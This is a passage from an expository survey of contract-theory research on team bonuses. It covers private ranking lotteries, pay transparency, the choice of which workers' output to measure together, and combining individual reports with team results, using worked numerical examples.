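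In *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (*American Economic Review*, 2021), Halac and colleagues let the principal tell each member only his own bonus. She still pays only on success and still wants everyone working to be the only equilibrium. In their model, secrecy lets her guarantee this at lower cost and with more equal bonuses.

### Hiding one bonus

In the two-member benchmark, a member who thinks his colleague will work with probability q needs a bonus of 4/(1 + q). Three cases matter here:

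- b_H = 4, if he expects his colleague to shirk
- b_L = 2, if he is certain that his colleague will work
- b_M = 2c/(1 − α²), or about 2.67, if he thinks the two equally likely

With public contracts, the guarantee costs b_H + b_L = 6. Suppose instead that the principal tosses a coin and promises member 1 a bonus of 4 on heads and 2 on tails. Member 2's bonus is 2.67. Both members know about the coin, but only member 1 learns how it landed.

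1. If member 1 has a bonus of 4, he works whatever his colleague does.
2. Member 2 therefore knows that his colleague works at least half the time, so 2.67 is enough to make him work.
3. Member 1 can work this out too. He knows that member 2 will work, so he also works when his own bonus is only 2.

Member 1 gets 3 on average, and the total is 5.67.

The principal can save more by making member 1 uncertain as well. In Halac and colleagues' next scheme, she picks one of three pairs of bonuses, each with probability 1/3.

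| Member 1's bonus | Member 2's bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 6.67 |
| 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 |
| 2.67 | 2 | 4.67 |

Member 1 works if he has 4. If member 2 has 2.67, he knows that she picked the first or second row. Member 1 has 4 in the first row, so member 2 has the even chance of a working colleague that he needs, and he works. If member 1 has 2.67, he knows that she picked the second or third row. Member 2 has 2.67 in the second row and so works, which gives member 1 the same even chance, and he works too. If member 2 has 2, he knows that member 1 has 2.67 and will work, so he also works. The average total is 5.56.

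### Leaders and followers

Longer lotteries reduce the cost further. In one described by Halac and colleagues, the principal secretly draws a starting number from 1 to m, each equally likely. She randomly picks one member as the leader and gives him that number, then gives the other member, the follower, the next number up. She shows each member only his own number and bonus, and doesn't tell him his role.

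A member with number 1 must be a leader, and a member with number m + 1 must be a follower. A member with any number in between is equally likely to be either. The principal pays 4 to the member with number 1, 2 to the member with number m + 1, and 2.67 to each of the others.

A member with number 1 works whatever happens. A member with number 2 knows that his colleague has either number 1 or number 3. There is an even chance that his colleague has number 1 and therefore works, which is enough to make him work too. A member with number 3 can then rely on a colleague with number 2 in the same way, and so on up to the member with the last number, whose colleague is certain to work.

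The expected total is 5.33 + 0.67/m.

| Possible starting numbers (m) | Expected total bonuses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5.67 |
| 3 | 5.56 |
| 10 | 5.40 |
| 100 | 5.34 |

With one possible starting number, this is the same as the public scheme. With a hundred, each member gets 2.67 in 99% of cases. She can bring the total as close as she likes to 2 × b_M, or 5.33, but can never reach it, because some number has to come with the bonus of 4.

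It may seem odd that two bonuses of 2.67 can guarantee effort here, when the same two bonuses in a public contract would let both members shirk. The rare bonus of 4 makes the difference, together with the numbers. If the principal told members their bonuses but not their numbers, someone with 2.67 would think it very unlikely that his colleague had 4, and both might shirk. The numbers connect each member to the rare case through a chain of neighbours. (She could also put the numbers into the contracts by making each bonus very slightly different.)

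The limit of 5.33 is the same as in the global-games approach, but here the principal creates the uncertainty herself.

### Why she should give no hints

Raising one member's confidence in the other lowers the other's confidence in return. If member 1 ranks first in 70% of cases, member 2 can count on member 1 in those cases, but member 1 can count on member 2 in only the remaining 30%. The principal therefore wants to know which member benefits most from a little more confidence.

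Raising q from 0 to 1/2 lowers the required bonus from 4 to 2.67, which saves 1.33. Raising it from 1/2 to 1 saves only another 0.67. Added confidence reduces the bonus most for the member who has the least confidence, so the principal should share confidence equally between identical members.

The same curve shows why she should reveal nothing about the ranking. Suppose she gives a member a hint that is equally likely to move q to 1/4 or 3/4. He then needs a bonus of 3.20 or 2.29, which averages about 2.74, more than the 2.67 he needs without the hint. The average rises because the necessary bonus is a convex function of the member's belief.

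Halac and colleagues' first theorem extends this to any team with complementary efforts. They first show that a principal who can guarantee effort by any scheme can do so at least as cheaply with a divide-and-conquer scheme, though its ranking may now be random. The theorem then reduces her problem to choosing a probability for each possible ranking. For a given set of probabilities, member i's bonus is

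b_i = c_i / (the average amount that i adds to the chance of success),

where the average covers all the rankings, and i adds his effort to that of the members ranked before him. She picks the probabilities that make the sum of these bonuses smallest. A longer version of the leader-and-follower lottery gets her as close as she likes to that sum, while members learn almost nothing about the ranking.

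This relies on the project having only two outcomes, success and failure. If partial success is also possible, the principal may want to reward pessimistic members for partial success and confident ones for full success. Halac and colleagues show that hints can then be useful.

### Equal bonuses for identical members

The second theorem shows that only one set of bonuses achieves the minimum cost, and that any sequence of schemes whose cost approaches the minimum must pay those bonuses with a probability approaching 1. It follows that two members with the same effort cost and the same influence on the project get the same bonus. Paying them unequally would cost the principal more, although it saves her money when contracts are public.

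For n identical members in the benchmark model, every ranking should be equally likely. The amounts that members add along any ranking sum to 1 − α^n, so each member adds (1 − α^n)/n on average and needs a bonus of nc/(1 − α^n). One person doing all n tasks alone would need the same bonus. The table compares total bonuses at c = 1 and α = 1/2.

| Members | Equal bonuses that permit effort | Private guarantee | Public guarantee |
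|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 10.29 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 17.07 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 | 100.10 | 2,046 |

With private contracts, the four employees in the hiring example would each get about 4.27, instead of 16, 8, 4 and 2. The guarantee would be worthwhile if a good hire were worth at least 18.2, compared with 32 under public contracts. Secrecy matters most in large teams, because the public guarantee pays very large bonuses to the first few members in the ranking.

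Small differences between members also no longer have a large effect on their bonuses when contracts are private. With effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, the public bonuses were about 8, 4 and 2, while the private ones are all about 3.43 and differ by less than 0.0001.

### Members with different costs

Suppose member 1's effort cost is 1 and member 2's is higher. The principal then has a reason to give member 2 more confidence, since the same change in confidence affects member 2's bonus more.

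| Member 2's cost | Chance that member 1 ranks first | Member 1's bonus | Member 2's bonus | Private total | Public total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.67 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 76% | 3.22 | 4.55 | 7.77 | 8 |
| 3 | 90% | 3.64 | 6.31 | 9.95 | 10 |
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 100% | 4 | 10 | 14 | 14 |

Secrecy saves the principal less as the members' costs diverge. Once member 2's cost reaches four times member 1's, secrecy saves nothing, so the principal can announce the ranking.

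Member 2 always has the larger bonus but the smaller markup over his cost. Halac and colleagues prove that this holds generally when only the number of people working affects success, and that a member's bonus always rises with his own cost. With public contracts, a member's bonus can fall as his cost rises, because a slightly higher cost can move him down the ranking. Member 1's bonus also rises with member 2's cost, because the principal then gives more assurance to member 2 and less to member 1.

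In larger teams, members fall into groups. Everyone knows the order of the groups but not the order within a group. With costs of 1, 1 and 9, the high-cost member always comes last and gets 18. The other two don't know which of them is first, and each gets 5.33. With public contracts, those two would get 8 and 4.

Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2022), in *On the Joint Design of Information and Transfers*, extend these results to teams in which it matters who works. They find that members with equal costs still get equal bonuses if their importance does not differ too much. Suppose member 1's task succeeds by luck half the time, as before, but member 2's succeeds by luck 60% of the time. The private guarantee pays each of them 2.86, or 5.71 in total, and puts member 1 first in three cases out of four. The public guarantee pays them 3.33 and 2.50 respectively, or 5.83 in total. By the same formula,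 private bonuses stay equal until member 2's chance of succeeding by luck reaches 2/3.

### What the lottery requires

The principal is strongly tempted to cheat. If members trust a lottery with a hundred starting numbers, she could tell both that they have number 101, which only a follower can have. Each would work for 2, and she would pay 4 in total. But if members suspected this, they would stop believing that anybody had number 1, and the chain would have no beginning. Halac and colleagues assume she can commit to the lottery. In practice, an outside administrator might have to draw the numbers and issue the contracts.

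Members must also agree on each one's chance of being the leader. Someone who puts his own chance at 60% instead of 50% needs a bonus of 2.86. At 2.67 he might shirk, and everyone with a higher number could then no longer rely on him to work. The principal could allow for some disagreement by paying two bonuses of 3, which together cost no more than the public guarantee and satisfy members who put their chance of being the leader as high as 2/3.

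A longer lottery also requires members to reason through more steps. Public contracts require only two, but a member with number 60 has to trust that number 59 relies on number 58, and so on down to number 1. The coin toss requires only three steps and already achieves half of the possible saving, so it may be more sensible for real people.

The principal can lose the whole saving if members can prove what their contracts contain. In the long lottery, two members who show each other bonuses of 2.67 know that neither has 4, so joint shirking becomes possible again. Halac and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which everybody discloses and the principal does no better than with public contracts. A member gains nothing by staying silent, because the others then assume that he has whichever contract would make them work least. Unsupported claims are probably less of a threat, since every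 member would like his colleague to believe that he has a large bonus.

Halac and colleagues also consider a stronger kind of secrecy, in which members don't know even their own bonuses. Suppose each member independently has a 10% chance of a guaranteed bonus of 4. Otherwise he gets 20 if his colleague has the guaranteed bonus, and nothing if not. A member without the guarantee knows he can be paid only if his colleague has it, and in that case his colleague works, so he works too. The expected total is 4.4, and it approaches 4, the cost of merely permitting effort, as the 10% shrinks towards zero. But in 81% of cases a successful team would receive nothing. Halac and colleagues think such contracts may be unrealistic, though discretionary bonuses do leave people unsure of their own pay.

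### Simpler ways to use uncertainty

A principal can also draw each member's bonus independently from the same distribution. Eliaz and Spiegler (2014), in *X-Games*, study this approach for a team of two and suggest that using the same distribution might represent a norm of fairness. In their example, the project always succeeds if both members work, succeeds a quarter of the time if only one works, and otherwise fails. Random bonuses then cost about 45% less than the equal fixed bonuses that would guarantee effort.

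In the two-member benchmark, she could draw a number q between 0 and 1 for each member and pay him a bonus of 4/(1 + q). His colleague then has a larger bonus with probability q, which is how likely he must think it is that his colleague will work before he works himself. Members with bonuses near 4 work, which gives those with slightly smaller bonuses a reason to work, and so on down to bonuses near 2. The expected total is 8 × ln 2, or about 5.55. This is more than 5.33 because a member's bonus now reveals something about his rank, which raises the amount she must pay.

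Moriya and Yamashita (2018), in *Asymmetric information allocation to avoid coordination failure*, keep the bonuses equal and public but let the principal decide who learns about the project. Suppose conditions are good or bad with equal probability. In good conditions, the first member to work adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success and the second adds 50. In bad conditions, they add 10 and 30. With an effort cost of 1, their formulas give the following bonuses for a guarantee:

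| Who learns the conditions | Bonus for each member |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 |
| One member | 3.33 |
| Both members | 10 |

At 3.33, the informed member is willing to work alone in good conditions. The uninformed member can count on this half the time, so his effort adds (50 + 10)/2 = 30 points on average, and he works too. The informed member can then rely on him in bad conditions. Good conditions have the same effect as the rare large bonus in the lottery, but the principal doesn't have to pay for them.

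This works only if efforts are complementary enough. If bad conditions reduce the value of effort too much, the informed member becomes so expensive to motivate that it is better to inform nobody. The scheme pays identical members equally but does not give them the same information.

### When secrecy makes promises worthless

Buffa and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In their model, the principal can't commit to a lottery or to anything else that a member doesn't see in his own contract.

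In the benchmark model, suppose a success is worth 5.8 to the principal and she counts on members to choose the good equilibrium. With public bonuses of 2 each, she expects 5.8 − 4 = 1.8, compared with 1.45 if she promises nothing. With private contracts, she could gain by secretly withdrawing member 1's bonus. He would shirk, member 2 would still work, and she would expect (5.8 − 2)/2 = 1.9. Member 2 can foresee this, so he won't work for a bonus of 2. If a success is worth more than 6, she has no reason to withdraw the bonus, because she would lose more from the lower chance of success than she would save.

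Buffa and colleagues let members choose any amount of effort, so the principal always has some temptation to cut one member's bonus without the other knowing. In their model, a success is worth 1, its probability is e₁^a₁ × e₂^a₂, and effort e costs e²/2. The exponents a₁ and a₂ measure the members' skill. If both are 0.5, the best public contracts pay each member 0.25 for a success, and the project succeeds 12.5% of the time. But if both members expected those contracts, the principal could secretly cut one bonus to about 0.19 and raise her expected payoff from 0.0625 to 0.0639. With private contracts, she ends up paying each member 0.20. The project then succeeds only 10% of the time, her expected payoff falls to 0.06, and both members are worse off too.

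The principal can recover some of the loss by giving one member a budget and letting him write his colleague's contract. This team leader sees how strong his colleague's incentives are, but he keeps too much of the money. With skills of 0.9 and 0.7, delegating raises the total budget from about 58% to 64% of the value of a success. The leader keeps 65% of the budget, but the principal's expected payoff is still about 24% higher than if she contracted with both members herself. With skills of 0.5 each, delegating would lower her payoff.

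A later version, *Privacy and Team Incentives* (Buffa, Liu and White, 2024), finds that the principal prefers a team leader when contracts are opaque enough, members' skills differ enough and output is sensitive enough to effort. Such a hierarchy is never optimal when contracts are public.

Goldmanis and Ray (2021), in *Team incentives under private contracting*, also find a drawback to private contracts, but they find an advantage too. Private contracts are immune to the kind of secret deal between an outsider and one member that Eswaran and Kotwal feared. However, the members then have to share the value of any extra output among themselves, which weakens their incentives just as Holmström's balanced budget does.

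These results conflict with those of Halac and colleagues less than they seem to. Secrecy helps a principal who can commit to known odds and fears a bad equilibrium, but it only gives her an opportunity to cheat if she can't commit and expects the good equilibrium anyway. Most employers never announce odds, so the second case fits ordinary pay secrecy better.

### Rules on pay transparency

Many governments and companies have made pay more open in the hope of reducing discrimination. In Halac and colleagues' model, a disclosure rule increases discrimination because the firm replaces two bonuses of about 2.67 with bonuses of 4 and 2. Halac and colleagues conclude that either transparency may worsen discrimination, or firms discriminate for reasons other than providing incentives cheaply.

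A prejudiced manager can use secrecy to hide favouritism, and Halac and colleagues accept that transparency might help in such cases. Their model also gives the firm all the bargaining power. They cite Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson, who find that transparency lets workers renegotiate to a common wage, but that firms then bargain harder and average wages fall.

In the model, disclosure raises members' total bonuses from 5.33 to 6, although the lower-paid member loses 0.67 while his colleague gains 1.33. If the law required open and equal bonuses, the simplest guarantee would cost 8 and members would gain even more, though Yuan's scheme of public choices would avoid this expense. Halac and colleagues point out, however, that members who dislike risk may prefer the equal private bonuses.

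The total payoff falls only if the higher cost stops a worthwhile project. With two members, guaranteeing effort is worth its cost to the principal if a success is worth at least 7.11 under private contracts, 8 under public ones and 10.67 under equal public ones. If a success is worth 7.5, the principal could profitably guarantee effort with private contracts, but with public ones she would have to give up on effort or accept the risk that the members don't work.

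Buffa and colleagues mention evidence that compulsory salary disclosure in Californian cities led to pay cuts and a 75% increase in the staff quit rate. This is weak evidence for or against either theory, because city salaries are not bonuses for a shared result.

Firms may also keep pay secret because workers compare what they earn. In Blumkin and Lagziel (2018), *Relative Ambition and the Role of Wage Secrecy in Labor Contracts*, a worker's effort equals his wage minus a fraction of what he believes his partner earns. Suppose that fraction is 0.9 and a pair produces only as much as its less hardworking member. With open and equal wages, each unit of output costs the firm 20, because every raise for one worker discourages the other. If the firm secretly pays about 56% of workers well and the rest nothing, the cost falls to 7.2. The unpaid workers produce nothing, but they lower what the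 paid workers expect their partners to earn, so the paid workers put in more effort. Secrecy goes with very unequal pay in this model but with equal pay in Halac and colleagues' model, so one can't tell from a ban on discussing salaries whether a firm pays its workers equally.

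## Which members' performance to measure together

Guaranteeing the effort of the four employees in the hiring example costs 30 with public contracts and about 17 with private ones, because each employee's bonus depends on three other people's work. The firm can also reduce that dependence by measuring more. If someone assesses the list of interviewees before the interviews begin, the firm can pay the first two employees if the list is good, and the other two if they turn that list into a good hire. Each employee then relies on only one colleague. The bonuses are 4 and 2 in each pair, or 12 in total, even with public contracts. Leaving aside the cost of the assessment, the guarantee is worthwhile if a good hire is worth at least 12.8, compared with 32 without the assessment.

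In *Monitoring Teams* (2024), Halac and colleagues ask how a principal should arrange such measurements when she can have only a few. Alchian and Demsetz had made monitoring the central problem of team production but did not ask whose performance to measure together.

### When the grouping makes no difference

The principal divides the members into a limited number of groups, called monitoring teams. For each monitoring team, she sees only whether everyone in it completed his task. If a team fails, she can't tell whose tasks failed or how many did. She can check each member separately if she can have as many monitoring teams as members, but if she can have only one, she sees only the joint result.

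People in the same monitoring team do not have to work side by side. The grouping affects what the principal knows, but the model assumes it does not affect output.

A member completes his task with probability p1 if he works and p0 if he shirks. (In the benchmark model, p1 is 1 and p0 is α.) His bonus depends only on the result of his own monitoring team. If everyone in a monitoring team of s people works, they all succeed with probability p1^s. If one of them shirks, this probability is multiplied by p0/p1. Member i, whose effort cost is c_i, is therefore willing to work alongside working teammates if

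b_i × p1^s × (1 − p0/p1) ≥ c_i.

He collects the bonus with probability p1^s, so the least the principal can expect to pay him is

b_i × p1^s = c_i × p1/(p1 − p0).

The size of the monitoring team does not affect a member's expected pay. For example, let p1 be 0.9, p0 be 0.45 and the effort cost be 1. A member whom the principal checks alone needs a bonus of 2.22 and gets it 90% of the time. In a monitoring team of four, he needs a bonus of 3.05 but gets it only about 66% of the time. His expected pay is 2 in both cases.

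The earlier result for two members, that monitoring is worthless to a principal who can count on trust, therefore holds for any grouping.

### What each teammate adds to the cost

If the principal wants a guarantee, Winter's ranking argument applies inside each monitoring team, so a member must be willing to work even if the k teammates ranked after him shirk. Their shirking multiplies the chance of a good result by (p0/p1)^k, whether or not he works himself. His effort then adds that much less to his expected pay, so his bonus has to rise by the inverse factor. His expected pay when everyone works is

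c_i × p1/(p1 − p0) × (p1/p0)^k.

Halac and colleagues call the last term the compensation factor. With the running values p1 = 1 and p0 = 1/2, a member's bonus is 2 × c_i × 2^k, which doubles with each teammate ranked after him. Members of other monitoring teams don't appear in the formula because their shirking can't affect his bonus.

The principal should therefore use every measurement she can get. If she takes any member out of a larger monitoring team and checks him separately, he no longer has to worry about anybody, and everyone who ranked ahead of him has one fewer teammate to worry about, so nobody's bonus rises and at least one falls.

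The table shows how quickly the cost of a guarantee falls for ten identical members with c = 1 and α = 1/2.

| Monitoring teams | Members in each | Total bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,046 |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 124 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 58 |
| 5 | 2 each | 30 |
| 10 | 1 each | 20 |

The second measurement saves 1,922, while going from five measurements to ten saves only 10. Halac and colleagues limit the number of measurements but do not assign them a cost. If each one cost 3, the principal should stop at five or fewer, still far short of checking everyone. She may need even fewer if team members monitor one another. In *Formal versus informal monitoring in teams*, Gershkov and Winter (2015) find that such peer monitoring can replace the principal's own when efforts are complementary.

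Smaller monitoring teams have one practical drawback. The principal owes a successful group its bonuses even if another group's failure ruins the project, so she needs money from another source to pay them. This can't happen in the benchmark when everyone works, but it can if members sometimes fail despite working.

### Equal sizes and mixed costs

The principal should spread the members across groups as evenly as possible. If she divided the ten members into groups of six and four, the bonuses would total 126 + 30 = 156, or 32 more than with two groups of five. The member ranked first in the group of six has five teammates after him and gets 64. If she moves him to the smaller group and ranks him first there, he has four teammates after him and gets 32. Nobody else is affected, since he works whatever the others do and his new teammates all rank after him. The same move saves money whenever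 two groups differ in size by more than one.

If members have different effort costs, it also matters who shares a monitoring team. Suppose two members have a cost of 1, two have a cost of 2, and the principal can form two monitoring teams. The low-cost members come first within each team, as Winter's ranking requires.

| Monitoring teams, by members' costs | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs: (1, 2) and (1, 2) | 4, 4 and 4, 4 | 16 |
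| Sorted pairs: (1, 1) and (2, 2) | 4, 2 and 8, 4 | 18 |
| Three and one: (1, 1, 2) and (2) | 8, 4, 4 and 4 | 20 |
| One team of four: (1, 1, 2, 2) | 16, 8, 8, 4 | 36 |

A principal who only wanted to permit effort would pay 2, 2, 4 and 4, a total of 12, under any of the four arrangements. With four monitoring teams, she could also guarantee effort for 12.

Mixed pairs are better than sorted pairs because they place the strategic risk on the low-cost members. Any division into pairs creates two risky places with a compensation factor of 2 and two secure places, ranked second, with a factor of 1. Doubling a bonus is cheaper when the member's effort cost is low, so the low-cost members should fill the risky places. Sorted pairs put a high-cost member in a risky place and a low-cost member in a secure one, and swapping these two members saves 2.

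Halac and colleagues extend this to any number of members. With n monitoring teams, the n members with the lowest costs form the first rank, the next n form the second rank, and so on. The principal puts one member of each rank into each monitoring team, though the last rank may have too few members for every team to get one. They call this grouping anti-assortative because it separates members with similar costs.

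For example, a principal could divide six members with costs of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 into two monitoring teams. The ranks are (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), and each team gets one member from each rank. The groups (1, 3, 5) and (2, 4, 6) would cost 30 + 44 = 74, while sorting the members into (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) would cost 86. The groups (1, 4, 5) and (2, 3, 6) also cost 74, because exchanging two members of the same rank doesn't change anyone's compensation factor. The principal therefore only needs to know roughly how costly effort is for each member.

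Under this grouping, a member's rank determines his markup across the whole organization, and low-cost members get larger markups. Halac and colleagues describe this as giving lower rents to members with higher costs. That is true when rent is measured relative to the cost of effort, but not always when it is measured in money. In the mixed pairs above, low-cost members each earn a rent of 3 and high-cost members each earn 2. If the high cost were 4 instead of 2, high-cost members would get bonuses of 8 and earn a rent of 4, more than their low-cost teammates.

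### When only neighbours can share a measurement

The firm in the hiring example can measure only some groups of employees together. It can assess the list of interviewees, which reflects the first two stages, and the quality of the hire given that list, which reflects the last two. But it can't assess the advertising and the choice of offers together without also assessing the selection of interviewees in between. Halac and colleagues represent such limits by placing the tasks on a line and requiring each monitoring team to cover an unbroken stretch of it.

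For identical members, the limit adds no cost, because the firm can always make the stretches equal. The firm should put its one intermediate check in the middle. Checking after the first or third stage instead would raise the cost of the guarantee from 12 to 16.

When costs are unequal, the best grouping may no longer be available. Suppose the four members with costs of 1, 1, 2 and 2 stand on the line in that order. Pairing each low-cost member with a high-cost one would leave gaps, so the principal must choose among the divisions below.

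| Division of the line | Total if the high cost is 2 | Total if the high cost is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted pairs | 18 | 30 |
| First three together, last one alone | 20 | 28 |
| First one alone, last three together | 22 | 34 |
| Mixed pairs (not possible on this line) | 16 | 24 |

Sorted pairs are best when the high cost is 2, but the three-one split is best when it is 4. Moving the third member of the sorted pairs into the first group cuts his bonus from 4 times his cost to twice his cost, because he now ranks last in a group of three instead of first in a pair. But the two low-cost members now have one more teammate ranked below them, so their bonuses double from 4 and 2 to 8 and 4. The move saves twice the high cost and adds 6, so it is worthwhile if the high cost exceeds 3.

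The principal then checks one of the high-cost members individually, and each low-cost member shares a measurement with two other people. On average, she monitors the high-cost members more closely. She keeps their monitoring teams small to protect them from strategic risk, because she cannot pair them with low-cost colleagues.

More generally, Halac and colleagues show that if costs rise along the line, later monitoring teams are never larger than earlier ones. For example, with costs of 1 to 6 in order, a team of four followed by a team of two costs 84, compared with 86 for two teams of three.

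If a high cost of effort reflects low skill, the theory predicts that more skilled people get larger markups and less supervision. Many workplaces fit this pattern, but it has simpler explanations. Unskilled work is often easier to check, as Alchian and Demsetz observed when comparing dock workers with lawyers, and skilled people can bargain for higher pay and more freedom.

### Random checks and other ways to measure

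The principal could do better still by choosing the monitoring teams at random. In the four-member example, she could draw one member and check him alone. He gets a bonus if he completed his task, and nobody else gets anything. Each member has a one-in-four chance of being drawn, so his bonus must be four times what he would need if she always checked him. That makes it 8 for a low-cost member and 16 for a high-cost one. The expected total is (8 + 8 + 16 + 16)/4 = 12, the same as under partial implementation. Since no one's pay depends on a colleague's work, the strategic risk disappears and everybody works.

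This uses only two monitoring teams at a time, the chosen member and everyone else, but it relies on members not knowing whom the principal will check. If they knew, the other three would shirk. So she must either set up the measurement after they have worked or hide it from them. Halac and colleagues consider both strong assumptions, because performance measures usually have to be set up in advance and members may notice which ones exist. They show that randomizing brings no gain if members can see the measures.

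Whether the objection is convincing depends on the work. If each of four consultants writes a chapter, a manager can pick one chapter afterwards and read it carefully. But nobody can judge later how well an interview panel questioned the candidates unless someone sat in or kept a record. The members must also trust the principal to draw fairly, because after everyone has worked, she would rather say she drew a low-cost member and pay 8 than admit she drew a high-cost one and pay 16.

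Another assumption is that each measurement is all-or-nothing, so a group passes only if every task is complete. A more lenient standard, such as passing a group of four if at least three tasks are complete, can remove the incentive to work. If members who work never fail, a member who expects his three teammates to work has no reason to work himself, since the group will pass anyway. No bonus, however large, can then make full effort an equilibrium. Halac and colleagues show that among standards that only divide outcomes into good and bad, the strict one is best if members who work are nearly certain to succeed. They don't cover measurements that reveal more, such as the number of completed tasks, which would probably also cost more to obtain.

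Monitoring teams can't overlap in the model either. When the principal measures progress at points along a line, this is less restrictive than it seems. To have one monitoring team for the first three hiring stages and another for the last two, the firm would need to assess results after the second, third and fourth stages. With those three assessments, it could instead measure the first two employees together and each of the others separately, and the guarantee would cost only 6 + 2 + 2 = 10. Overlapping groups might still be useful where tasks don't follow one another in sequence, and Halac and colleagues leave that question open.

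The results on mixing are also less general than those on the number of measurements. If members differ in how likely they are to succeed when they work, rather than in their effort cost, each person's bonus depends on who his teammates are. A highly capable teammate who shirks does more damage than a less capable one, because more was expected of him. Extra measurements still always save money, but no simple rule covers every way of dividing the members. Halac and colleagues show that mixing is still best with two levels of ability if the less able members succeed only slightly more often when they work than when they shirk.

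### Mixed teams in garment factories

As evidence for mixed grouping, Halac and colleagues point to a large clothing manufacturer in India. *No Line Left Behind* (Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues, 2023) studies six of its factories in Bengaluru, using daily records from 2013 to 2016 on 23,608 workers on 120 production lines. A typical line has about 60 workers and one line manager. All of them earn a bonus on any day when their line produces more than a set minimum, whatever the other lines do, so each line is what the theory calls a monitoring team.

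More than half of the workers moved between lines at some point, so Adhvaryu and colleagues could separate a worker's own productivity from the effect of the line manager. They found that better workers tended to work under worse managers. The correlation between worker and manager quality was −0.16, and it stayed between −0.11 and −0.22 when they used other methods.

The factories did this on purpose. Adhvaryu and colleagues surveyed 80 production managers, who each oversee several lines. 91% said they would move workers to keep a line from falling behind, and nearly all of those said they would send good workers to the slow line.

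This resembles the mixed grouping, but the stated reason is different. Half of the production managers said a single late order could cost the firm a substantial amount of money, and a third said it could lose the firm the customer. Adhvaryu and colleagues found more mixing on orders from the largest buyers, and an increase just after those orders arrived. Both patterns are explained by a fear of missing deadlines but not by workers' doubts about one another's effort, since there is no obvious reason for those doubts to grow when such an order arrives.

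Two other details fit the theory poorly. The bonus rises steadily once a line passes the minimum, whereas the theory assumes that a group either succeeds or fails. The firm also records how many pieces each worker completes every day, yet it pays bonuses by line. According to the theory, a firm that wanted to guarantee effort as cheaply as possible would use those individual records.

Adhvaryu and colleagues estimate that total productivity would rise by 1 to 4% if the best workers worked under the best managers. The theory leaves out this loss from mixing. When people whose performance is measured together also work together, a principal has to weigh any savings on bonuses against such a loss.

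### Combining individual and team measures

Many firms know the team's result and have some information about individuals, such as working hours or a supervisor's report. Holmström (1979) established the principle in contract theory that pay should depend on every measure that adds information about effort. *Monitoring Team Members* (Camboni and Porcellacchia, 2025) shows that a firm should sometimes ignore this principle if it wants a guarantee.

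In the model, the firm gets a report on whether each member worked. Each report is correct with probability p, which is between 50% (a coin toss) and 100%. The firm also sees whether the project succeeds. It can base a member's pay on his report, the project's outcome, or both.

In the two-member benchmark with reports that are 80% accurate, if a member's bonus depends only on his own report, working raises his chance of getting it from 20% to 80%, whatever his colleague does. He needs a bonus of 1/0.6, or 1.67, to be willing to work, and his expected pay is 1.33.

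The firm could instead pay the bonus only if a member gets a good report and the project succeeds. A member whose colleague works gets the bonus with probability 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if he works, and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 if he shirks. A bonus of 1/0.7 is enough to make him work, and his expected pay is only 1.14. The combined contract is cheaper because a shirker now needs luck with both the report and the project. But if he expects his colleague to shirk, the two probabilities fall to 0.4 and 0.05. He then needs a bonus of 1/0.35, so his expected pay is 2.29 when both work.

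| Contracts | Expected pay of member 1 | Expected pay of member 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both combined, effort permitted but not guaranteed | 1.14 | 1.14 | 2.29 |
| Both combined, effort guaranteed | 2.29 | 1.14 | 3.43 |
| Both individual | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| One individual, one combined | 1.33 | 1.14 | 2.48 |

The cheapest way to guarantee that both members work is to use one contract of each kind. Member 1 has to be willing to work even if member 2 doesn't, and a bonus that depends on the project makes this expensive. Leaving the project's result out of member 1's contract costs the firm 0.19, but it avoids paying an extra 1.14 for strategic risk. Member 2 can then count on member 1 to work, so the firm can safely base member 2's pay on all its information about him, including the project's result.

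Camboni and Porcellacchia find that at least one member has a combined contract unless the reports are perfect, but that most members of a larger team may have individual ones. In the four-member benchmark, the firm should give three members individual contracts if reports are more than 60% accurate, two if accuracy is between about 54% and 60%, and one if it is between about 52% and 54%. At 80% accuracy, the best guarantee costs 5.14. Four combined contracts would cost 17.14, and without any reports the guarantee would cost 30. Even very unreliable information about individuals can therefore be valuable to a firm that fears mistrust.

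Unlike Winter's result, this one can also apply when efforts are substitutable. In the earlier example of two engineers looking for the same fault, suppose reports are 90% accurate and each engineer has an effort cost of 1. A combined contract rewards a good report only if someone finds the fault, so a good report is worth less to an engineer who expects his colleague to shirk. His own search would matter more in that case, but the drop in the report's value outweighs this. The cheapest way to guarantee effort again uses one individual contract, with expected pay of about 1.13, and one combined contract, with expected pay of about 1.11.

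Members whose reports are more accurate should get the individual contracts. In the two-member benchmark with accuracies of 90% and 70%, this costs about 2.40, while the reverse costs about 2.81. The project's result adds most to what the firm knows about a member whose own report is inaccurate, so the firm would lose most by ignoring the result for that member. Camboni and Porcellacchia's *Online Appendix for "Monitoring Team Members"* also considers members who differ in skill but not in the accuracy of their reports. If efforts are complementary and the firm can't make a bonus depend on both measures at once, the most skilled members get the individual contracts and higher pay.

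Camboni and Porcellacchia cite a 2019 survey by Payscale, a company that sells data on pay, to show that firms make little use of team results. More than 70% of the American firms surveyed had some form of variable pay. Of those, about 90% paid bonuses for individual performance and 28% for team performance. The theory fits these figures, but so do other explanations. Employees who dislike risk may not want their pay to depend on colleagues, and many team members also have work of their own that a firm can judge separately. The garment manufacturer keeps individual records and pays line bonuses, the reverse of what the theory recommends.

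### Why members compete to be visible

Members can often influence how much the firm learns about them. They can seek time with their manager and document what they do, or resist surveillance and write vague reports. Camboni and Porcellacchia therefore add a stage in which each member chooses the accuracy of his own report before the firm sets the contracts.

If the firm relies on trust, members want to be hard to observe, because accurate reports reduce their rents. If members can hide freely, each makes the report about him uninformative. In the two-member benchmark, each then gets the usual bonus of 2, and the firm pays 4 in total.

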